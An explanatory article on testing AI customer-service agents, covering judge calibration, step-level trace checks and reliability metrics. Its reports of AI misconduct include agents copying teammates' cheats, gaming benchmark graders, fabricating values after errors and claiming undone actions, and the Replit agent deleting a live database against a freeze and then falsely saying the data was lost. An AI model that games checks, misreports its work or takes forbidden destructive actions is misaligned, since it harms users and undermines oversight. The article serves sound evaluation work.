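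Agents that share a record of their work can copy each other's cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In the first round, with no earlier work to copy, 33% of agents cheated after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. If the refund agent keeps notes between conversations, the shop should delete any that describe a shortcut, because marking them as errors may not be enough.

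Agent benchmarks are often easy to cheat on. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches a benchmark's scoring system for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Common causes were that the agent and the grader shared an environment, that the agent could access the answers, or that the grader trusted results the agent could alter. The audit does not show that published scores were obtained this way. On four benchmarks with basically sound designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

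The shop can avoid most of these problems by running its grader on a separate machine, after the agent has stopped, and keeping the answer key where the agent's tools can't reach it. It also has to be careful about what it rewards, because an agent rewarded for closing tickets may learn to close them without resolving the problem.

### Checking a model judge against experts

A database check can't establish whether a refusal is clear and polite. Having employees read every reply would cost $3,000 a month, while a model can do it for a small fraction of that. But a model judge has its own biases and blind spots, so practitioners use expert judgments to calibrate cheaper graders, as El Filali and Bedar describe. A model judge can also be manipulated by the text it reads. A customer's message might contain "this request was handled perfectly", and the tester has to make sure the judge treats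 this as evidence and never as an instruction.

To check the judge, the shop draws a random sample of runs and has experienced employees grade them by the same written criteria, without seeing the judge's verdicts. It then measures the share of good runs the judge accepts and, separately, the share of bad runs it accepts. A single agreement rate can mislead. If 96% of the runs are good, a judge that accepts every run agrees with the employees 96% of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

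With those two rates, the shop can correct the judge's overall score. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of good runs the judge accepts and $b$ the share of bad runs it accepts. The judge's pass rate $m$ combines the good runs it accepts with the bad ones it lets through:

$$m = a\theta + b(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of all runs, including 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The true success rate is then $(0.80-0.30)/(0.95-0.30)$, or about 77%. The correction is only three points because the two kinds of error partly cancel. METR's adjustment is the same calculation with $a = 0.68$ and $b = 0$, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch.

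The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because $a$ and $b$ are also estimates. If the 80% comes from 200 runs and the experts' sample contained 100 good and 100 bad runs, the standard error is about 5 points, and the 95% range is roughly 67% to 87%. If bad runs are scarce in a random sample, the experts have to grade more runs to estimate $b$ precisely.

The rates can also change when the agent does. A new model might write more persuasive refusals, so that the judge accepts 50% of bad runs instead of 30%. The same 80% pass rate would then mean a true success rate of 67%. The shop should repeat the check whenever it changes the agent, the judge or the judge's instructions. A corrected rate above 100% or below zero is a sign that the old error rates may no longer apply. (The correction also takes the experts' verdicts as the truth, so two employees should grade some of the same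 runs to see how often they disagree.)

Such a judge can't enforce the shop's limit of four serious errors in 200 runs. With an agent at that limit, it would reject about ten of the 196 good runs and three of the four bad ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms and one bad refund would get through. If the agent made eight errors instead of four, the judge's pass rate would fall by only 1.3 points, less than the standard error of a pass rate from 200 runs.

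For the release decision, employees can read all 200 runs for $300, and the database check can catch wrong amounts they might overlook. The judge is more useful during development, when the shop may run hundreds of cases after every change and mainly needs to know which traces to read first.

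## Checking tool use and the steps taken

An end-state check examines only the records left after a run, so it can pass a correct refund even if nobody at the shop would have approved of how the agent made it. The agent may have opened another customer's account, paid twice and then reversed one payment, or guessed correctly which of two kettles was broken. The lucky guess would most distort a forecast of the agent's performance, because an agent that guesses will often be wrong with later customers. A grader can find evidence of all three by reading the trace call by call.

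### One refund, call by call

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The shop's rules require the agent to confirm her identity with a postcode before it pays anything. In this invented run, the agent makes eight calls:

1. Find the customer by email address. The tool returns one account.
2. List her orders. They include a $64 kettle delivered nine days ago and an $89 kettle delivered four months ago.
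3. List the orders of another customer with the same surname. The tool returns them along with a home address.
4. Refund the $64 kettle. The payment system times out.
5. Refund the $64 kettle again. The payment system confirms the refund.
6. Look up the payment status. It shows two refunds of $64.
7. Cancel one of them. The tool returns "request received".
8. Close the ticket.

The cancellation goes through an hour later, the customer has her $64 and the run passes the end-state check. It fails all seven of these checks on its steps:

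| Check | What happened in this run | Rate to report |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent need a tool? | Call 3 served no purpose. | Needless calls ÷ all calls; skipped calls ÷ calls the task required |
| Did it pick the right tool? | After the time-out it needed the status look-up, but it sent a second refund. | Calls to the wrong tool ÷ calls where the agent needed some tool |
| Did it supply correct arguments? | The customer never said which kettle had cracked, so the order number in call 4 was a guess. | Calls with a wrong or unsupported argument ÷ calls to the right tool |
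| Did it keep to the permitted order? | It paid without asking for the postcode. | Calls made too early ÷ calls that have a precondition |
| Did it read the result correctly? | It treated a time-out as a failed payment. | Misread results ÷ results that a later step relied on |
| Did it confirm success? | It checked the refunds but not the cancellation. | Unconfirmed changes ÷ calls that change a record |
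| Did it cause side effects? | The trace now contains a stranger's address, and the customer's bank statement shows an extra credit and debit. | Runs with a side effect ÷ all runs |

Measuring errors as a share of all tool calls can hide a problem. Suppose an agent makes 1,600 calls over 200 runs, including 210 refund calls, ten of which are duplicates. The duplicates are 0.6% of all calls but 4.8% of refund calls, and an agent could lower the first figure just by making more harmless look-ups. The margin of error should be based on the number of runs, because calls within a run influence one another and so provide far less information than 1,600 independent observations would.

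One mistake can also cause several checks to fail. The misread time-out led directly to the second refund, so counting both as errors makes the agent look worse than it is. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes the same double penalty in AgentPex, a tool for grading traces, and leaves a remedy to future work. The shop can simply record the earliest failed check and list whatever followed from it as a consequence.

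### How often a correct result hides a broken rule

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state by breaking a rule. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and had a model judge read each transcript alongside the policy. The judge checked whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy truthfully, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one of these six checks.

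On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% when runs also had to pass all six checks. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3 from 68% to 16%, so Kimi moved ahead of Mistral. After a customer agreed to an action, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry it out but never made the tool call, while Mistral's errors included miscalculated refunds.

GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have inflated its own result. Cao and colleagues manually checked all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but checking only flagged runs doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. They also concede that any violation disqualifies a run in their test, whether the agent misstated one rule or made a forbidden payment.

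AgentPex uses a model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then has model judges check the trace against those rules. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that got full marks on τ²-bench, 48 broke at least one rule. Sharma and colleagues report that 449 of this model's 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In 11 others, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator, and the example they quote, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct. OpenAI's o4-mini never mixed text and tool calls, but seven times it changed an account without verifying who the customer was. Those seven violations matter more to the shop than the 449. The share of runs with "any violation" is therefore not much use until someone sorts the violations by severity, as the shop has already done for its failures.

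### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contained

Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs with Docent, a program that uses a language model to find behaviour that researchers describe. Their main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark.

Some of the behavior the paper reports may not be cheating. It describes three of the eight cases in which an agent came across a benchmark's answer online, and in two of those three the agent carried on without using the answer. The shortcuts on CORE-Bench were more clearly cheating. One agent asked to reproduce a study's results ran into errors, so it edited the study's script and typed in made-up values.

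The researchers also searched the logs of τ-bench's airline tasks, where all the customers and cards are simulated. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. In another run it paid with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. GPT-5 also used a wrong payment method, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100. These examples come from the harness that had leaked test tasks, and the researchers threw out its scores. The examples show that capable models make such errors, but can't be used to estimate how often.

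Failed tool calls were nearly useless as a warning sign. On SciCode, where a run counted as successful if it passed any subtask, the search found at least one failed call in 98% of unsuccessful runs and in every successful one. On CORE-Bench, it found one in 90% of unsuccessful runs and 84% of successful ones. Recovery from an error was more informative. CORE-Bench runs in which the agent found a file after an initial failed search succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. Agents that tested their own work also succeeded more often on SciCode, at 50% compared with 27%, but on CORE-Bench the difference was only about three percentage points.

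These findings don't show that recovery or self-testing causes success, since stronger models probably do more of both and easier tasks leave more room for a second try. Still, they suggest that the shop should record both the failed call and what the agent did next. Hand checks of three of the search criteria confirmed 87%, 94% and 100% of the flagged transcripts. The researchers didn't estimate how many cases the search missed, because the transcripts are too long and complex to make that practical.

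### What tool-use benchmarks measure

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts these benchmarks by whether they test individual calls, whole tasks or interaction. Some of the individual-call benchmarks cover a single row of the table above. *When2Call* (2025) covers whether the model needs a tool at all. *RealControlBench* (2026) reuses 3,109 of its cases. The model should make a call in 1,226 of them, ask for a missing detail in 873, and abstain in 1,010 because it has no suitable tool. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool even though it may have memorised an answer, and the grader looks for skipped calls, ignored results and invented information. The other 250 need no tool, which lets the benchmark penalise an agent that calls one every time.

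MCP-Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, is the benchmark with the most complete public scores. It runs on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real servers. Each task takes three to six tool calls, and the agent has to find the right tools among 10 to 25, some of which are plausible but useless. A model judge then checks the final answer against a list of facts, giving half marks for each fact that is partly correct, and the agent passes if it gets at least 75% of the marks.

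The best score in the paper was 62.3%, by Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. The same model now scores 69.8%. In October 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 led with 88.1%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2%. That lead is too small to mean much, both because the margins of error were about two points each and because the judge in the original paper agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time. The pass mark would also be too lenient for the shop's refunds, since an answer with four facts passes even if one of them, such as the refund amount, is wrong.

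Scale AI's breakdown of failures is more useful to a tester than the ranking, although it mostly covers older models. On average, the agent called no tool in 36% of failures. In about 26% it stopped after completing part of the task, and in 14% it picked the right tool but got the arguments wrong.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026) synthesizes 27 papers on 19 benchmarks and groups the failures they report into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faults in the measurements. It finds real progress on choosing a tool for a single call, on short web tasks and on narrow coding tasks. But when a request lacked a necessary detail, models tended to make it up instead of asking, as the CRUX agent did with its phone number.

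Their most relevant finding for step checks is that an agent can handle the parts of a task well and still fail the whole task. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning multi-day itineraries, GPT-4 met all the constraints in only 0.6% of its plans, though it met individual constraints far more often. Later systems reached about 65% with the help of external checking programs. An agent could therefore do well on every rate in the shop's table and still get many refunds wrong, so these rates can't replace the end-state check.

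The synthesis is a narrative review without a pre-registered protocol, and many of its numbers are old. For example, it gives the top 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified as "above 50-60%", well below what developers were already reporting. Its failure rates are therefore unreliable as current estimates, but its list of failure types is a good source of test cases.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without the human approval he required.

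The agent also wrote that Lemkin couldn't get the data back, which was false. He tried the rollback function and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

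After the rollback, a check of the end state could have found the records back in place. Only the command log would have shown that the agent had exceeded its authority. The agent's own account was a poor substitute for the log because it was wrong about the rollback. Its explanation that it had "panicked" is also generated text and doesn't establish why it ran the command.

The freeze existed only as an instruction, and Lemkin complained that he had no way to enforce it. The Register reported that the agent broke it again seconds after he posted that complaint. Masad responded with remedies that didn't depend on the agent following instructions. Replit automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

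The shop can test for the same problem. In 20 runs, it could tell the agent that refunds are on hold until Monday, then have the simulated customer press for one today. It could then report the share of those runs in which the agent attempted a refund, including attempts the payment system blocked.

### Should a grader score the steps or the outcome?

Researchers disagree about how much an agent's steps should count in its evaluation. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) objects that many benchmarks measure only final success, not the accuracy of each step. Step scores are also useful in practice because they help diagnose a failed run instead of just giving it a zero.

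Checking an agent's steps becomes a problem when the grader accepts only one correct sequence. TRAJECT-Bench lists reference tool calls for each task. In the version that *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) uses, a tool returns its recorded result only if the agent makes a listed call with the right arguments, and any other call returns a general failure message. This makes the test easy to repeat, but an agent that takes another valid route can't finish. At the shop, one agent might start from the customer's account and another from the order number, and both could be right.

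Less rigid plans have a milder form of the problem. In one airline run, an agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but AgentPex marked it down for not looking them up again afterwards. That step came from a plan a model had predicted for the task. Sharma and colleagues defend the step by noting, correctly, that tools can fail silently, but other testers might call it optional.

By contrast, Bandi and colleagues use each task's reference sequence only to diagnose failures, so the agent can pass by any route. This suits a benchmark that grades the facts in an answer, but it suits refunds less well because the calls themselves move money and expose personal data. I suspect this difference between tasks explains much of the dispute.

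Step checks alone aren't enough to grade an agent either. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex's score for following output rules to predict which runs τ²-bench had marked as failures. With one plausible cut-off, they identified only 48% of those runs.

The usual compromise is to grade the outcome and name a few actions that fail a run whatever its outcome. Let $U$ be 1 if the end state is right and 0 if not, and let $F_j$ be 1 if forbidden action $j$ occurs in the trace. The run's grade is then

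$$G = U \prod_j (1 - F_j)$$

which is 1 only if the result is right and none of the forbidden actions occurred. The shop's list might be:

- paying before the postcode check;
- opening the account of anyone except the verified customer;
- sending a second refund for the same item without first looking up the payment status;
- paying more than $100 without staff approval;
- telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the trace contains no confirmation.

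The kettle run breaks the first three rules and fails. An agent that makes a few unnecessary look-ups in the customer's own account still passes, and the shop can deal with the wasted calls later. A program can check the first four rules from the trace, but a person or a model judge has to interpret the message to check the last one.

Each rule needs careful wording, because a ban on any second refund in a conversation would fail an agent that correctly refunded two broken kettles. The list also covers only what someone thought to include, so employees should keep reading some complete traces and add rules when they find something new. The shop should keep separate counts of the forbidden calls that its software blocks and those that go through.

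Reading traces by machine is cheap enough to do for every run. AgentPex made about nine model calls per trace, which cost about two cents. At that rate, checking the shop's 200 test runs would cost roughly $4, compared with $300 for having employees read them all.

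## Measuring reliability with repeated runs and deliberate disturbances

Running the 200 test requests once shows how often the refund agent succeeds, but not whether it handles the same request consistently. To find out, the shop has to run each request several times, both unchanged and with changes such as different customer wording, a different date format or a failing payment system. Repeats are cheap once the test environment exists. At a hypothetical 5 cents per attempt, five runs of all 200 requests cost $50, plus grading.

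### At least one success, or success every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs of a task with two measures, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several solutions and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the customer-service benchmark, proposed pass^k for jobs where nobody can pick the best attempt afterwards. For the shop, pass^5 is the chance that five customers with the same complaint all get the right treatment.

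If a tester runs a task $n$ times and $c$ runs succeed, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all such groups that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k takes the share that contain only failures and subtracts it from 1. The tester does this for each task and then averages over the tasks.

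Suppose the agent handles the cracked-kettle request correctly in eight of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. The estimate of pass@5 is 1, because only two runs failed, so any group of five includes a success.

A simpler way to estimate pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five of five runs, is to raise its observed success rate to the fifth power. A rate of 0.8 gives 0.33. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why this shortcut is too optimistic on average. An observed rate that is too high by chance raises the estimate more than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, pass^5 is 0.33, but the shortcut with ten runs gives 0.41 on average.

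### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request. Agent B always handles the same 90% of requests correctly and always fails on the other 10%. Each would make about 200 errors in the shop's 2,000 monthly requests, and a single pass through a test set couldn't distinguish them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
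| pass@5 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

With agent B, the shop can look for what the failed requests have in common, perhaps an earlier partial refund, and send all such requests to staff. B would make no errors on the rest. Agent A's failures have no such pattern, and two customers with the same complaint can get different decisions, so the shop would have to review everything or get a better agent. But if the shop can't recognise the difficult requests in advance, B's customers are no better off than A's.

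The table also shows why the tester has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the overall 90% pass rate to the fifth power gives 0.59 for both agents, which is badly wrong for B.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two, and a change that raises average success can move them toward B. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on a benchmark of business tasks. The trained version did better on single runs in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 points. The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared by pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

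*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that look for the causes of system failures. Switching from a weaker model to a stronger one raised the share of cases an agent solved at least once in three rounds by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share it solved in some rounds but not others fell from about a third to 7% or 8%. With the weaker model, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three rounds, so comparing two designs on one round each could have ranked the worse one higher.

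### Error bars when runs share tasks

Five runs of 200 requests produce 1,000 results, but they carry less information about future customers than 1,000 different requests would. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester runs $M$ randomly chosen tasks $N$ times each, the standard error of the average success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v + w/N}{M}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the true success rates from task to task and $w$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. More repeats shrink only the part with $w$. More tasks shrink both.

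Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can greatly understate the standard error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. This widened the 95% range from 43%–53% to roughly 34%–63%. A tester can avoid the mistake by averaging each task's runs first and then calculating the standard error from those averages.

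This affects how the shop should spend a budget of 1,000 runs. With agent A, the standard error of the average is about 0.9 points whether the shop runs 200 requests five times each or 1,000 requests once. With agent B, repeats don't make the average more precise, so the standard error is 2.1 points for 200 requests but 0.9 for 1,000. New requests are therefore at least as good as repeats for estimating the average, but only repeats can show which kind of agent the shop has. The shop could run most requests once and a random subset five times.

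The calculation assumes that the shop wants to estimate how the agent will do on future requests. If the shop only wants to compare two versions on a fixed test set, it can reduce the uncertainty as far as it likes with more runs. Neither approach corrects for a test set with the wrong mix of requests.

Comparing two versions on the same tasks is also much more precise than comparing two separate scores, because the difficulty of the tasks cancels out. In the retail part of Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, each version's success rate on the 98 tasks had a standard error of about 4 points. The trained version was 3.9 points better, and the standard error of that difference was only 0.8. The same method can measure a disturbance's effect on one agent.

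### What 300 clean runs allow

The shop could justify dropping review after 63 checks in a row found no error. The same calculation gives an upper bound on how often an agent that broke no rule in testing will break one in use. If the chance of a violation is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$, so a tester who has seen no violations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

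After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the violation rate is 1%, so the refund agent could still commit as many as 20 violations a month. A single violation in those 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 32 a month. To bring the limit down to one a month, the shop would need 6,000 clean runs. These would cost only $300 in usage fees, but they also have to be graded, and a judge that misses one violation in five would make the calculated limit too low.

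If the 300 runs are 60 requests with five runs each, and some feature of the request causes the violation every time, the shop has only 60 independent observations. The upper limit on the violation rate is then 5%, or 100 violations a month. The usual standard error doesn't help because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, it is estimated as zero after an unbroken series of successes, even though the true success rate may be well below 100%.

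### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability apart from accuracy. They compared how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other safety-critical systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions, and robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how much harm its failures do. Twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, cover these dimensions:

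| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of one task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same types of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, relative to normal |
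| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data and tool formats, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
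| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

For outcome consistency, let $s$ be the share of a task's runs that succeed. The task's score is

$$(2s - 1)^2$$

and the metric is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Agent B would score 1. Agent A would score 0.64 after very many runs and about 0.71 on average with five, because a few runs often agree by chance. An agent that fails every task also scores 1. That is deliberate, since the metric is supposed to capture reliability and leave ability to the accuracy score.

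The robustness metrics divide accuracy under a disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The score can't exceed 1, so chance differences between the two tests can only lower the score of an agent that the disturbance doesn't affect. Such an agent would average slightly less than 1.

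For predictability, the model rates its confidence in its own work. Calibration sorts $N$ results into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its actual success rate $\bar{y}_b$, weighted by the number of results $n_b$ in the group:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \right\rvert$$

A model that always reports 90% confidence and succeeds 55% of the time would score 0.65 for calibration. If the refund agent succeeds on 90% of requests and reports 90% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but staff can't tell which requests to check. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$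 over all results, where $c_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Compliance and harm severity make up the separate safety score that the shop rejected as a release rule. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that change the outside world or keep a memory. Both would matter to the shop, which must be able to reverse a wrong refund and stop the agent.

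### How the study tested 15 models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The benchmarks were GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations, and each question has one short correct answer.

Each model ran every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero wherever a model allowed it. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

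The researchers then introduced three kinds of disturbance. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words, but kept all the information. For example, a question about the population of France's capital became a fragment that mentioned only "the country w/ eiffel tower". To change the environment, the researchers renamed fields in the tools' answers, replaced 14:00 with 2:00 PM and wrapped the data in an extra layer. To test fault robustness, they disrupted 20% of tool calls with time-outs, server errors, refusals because of too many requests, and garbled or empty answers. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the traces for violations.

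### Small gains in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than the open web does, though they don't rule out other causes.

All models often failed on tasks they solved in other runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model finds more ways to approach a task. Agents chose similar types of action in each run but varied the order. Costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

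Faults and format changes had little effect on most models, but rewording greatly reduced the accuracy of some. On Princeton's GAIA leaderboard, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. When questions were reworded, agents kept between 66% and 100%. On the airline tasks, rewording had little effect on most of the leading models. An agent that misunderstands an airline request still has only a few possible tool calls, whereas one that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different search.

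*Predictability.* Recent models, especially Claude models, gave more realistic confidence ratings than earlier ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent had a discrimination score of 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. Even on τ-bench, keeping only the highest-confidence results didn't noticeably raise accuracy for most models. The exceptions, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, improved only modestly. The shop therefore can't assume that sending the agent's least confident decisions to staff will catch most of its errors.

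On safety, the newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model. This is a problem for an agent that issues refunds.

The GAIA leaderboard also shows how the overall reliability score can mislead. One agent with 25.7% accuracy and another with 76.2% both score 0.82. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, has the same outcome consistency as the most accurate, at 79.2%, because failing every time counts as consistent. This supports the claim that reliability and accuracy are different, but it also means that a buyer who sorted the list by reliability alone could choose an agent that gets about three in four questions wrong.

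### How hard was the fault test?

The good results on faults need a large qualification, because the test was milder than a fault rate of 20% suggests. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the software around the tools retries a failed call up to three times before it reports an error. The retries work with a probability of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that end in a fault the agent can see is therefore

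$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

An agent that makes ten tool calls in a run has only a 19% chance of encountering a fault. The high scores may result as much from the retries as from the models.

The pseudocode also never executes a call that ends in failure, so it leaves out the most dangerous case for the shop, in which a payment goes through but the confirmation times out. An agent that simply tries again does well in the study's test but pays the customer twice in this case. *SSCBench* (2026) addresses whether fault tests provide valid evidence, which has become a research question of its own.

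Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice, used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and relied on a model to judge violations. They also acknowledge that other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The final paper corrects the February preprint's mistaken definition of outcome consistency, so older quotations of that metric may be out of date.

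### Does ability make reliability redundant?

Reliability is worth measuring separately as long as agents make mistakes, because two agents with equal accuracy below 100% can differ in reliability as much as A and B do. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that is always right is always consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection for perfect accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tasks as agents improve.

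That reply justifies measuring reliability, but it doesn't show that reliability lags behind ability everywhere. The switch to a stronger model in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* bought mostly reliability. Rabanser and colleagues' own data include a similar case. On the 26 airline tasks, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* report these scores for two OpenAI models released four months apart:

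| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration and discrimination improved a lot along with accuracy, while outcome consistency hardly changed. These scores come from few runs. The figures match three runs per task, although the paper describes five. On that basis, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.2 on six. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of 78 runs and GPT-5.2 in four, a difference too small to show that the newer model is less compliant. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

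Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that can reach its goal by several routes may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that adopters can leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. The shop should want the same decision for the same request but has little reason to care whether the agent checks the photo or the delivery date first, so it could drop the two metrics about actions. However, a single reliability score then has no fixed meaning, because two adopters with different weights can rank the same agents differently.

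Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics would have given early warning of well-known failures. One example is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages. A poor calibration score might have revealed that the chatbot tended to give wrong answers confidently, but nobody ran the metrics on that chatbot. A test question about the bereavement policy would have found the error more directly.

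### No newer models on the dashboard

The study has a public dashboard, but it hasn't kept up with new releases. In late November 2026, Princeton University's *Key Findings* still described results over 24 months of model development and mentioned no models released after the study. Princeton University's *HAL*, the home page of the same team's general agent leaderboard, announces a pause in adding new models there too. The findings therefore don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and an adopter considering either model has to run its own reliability tests.

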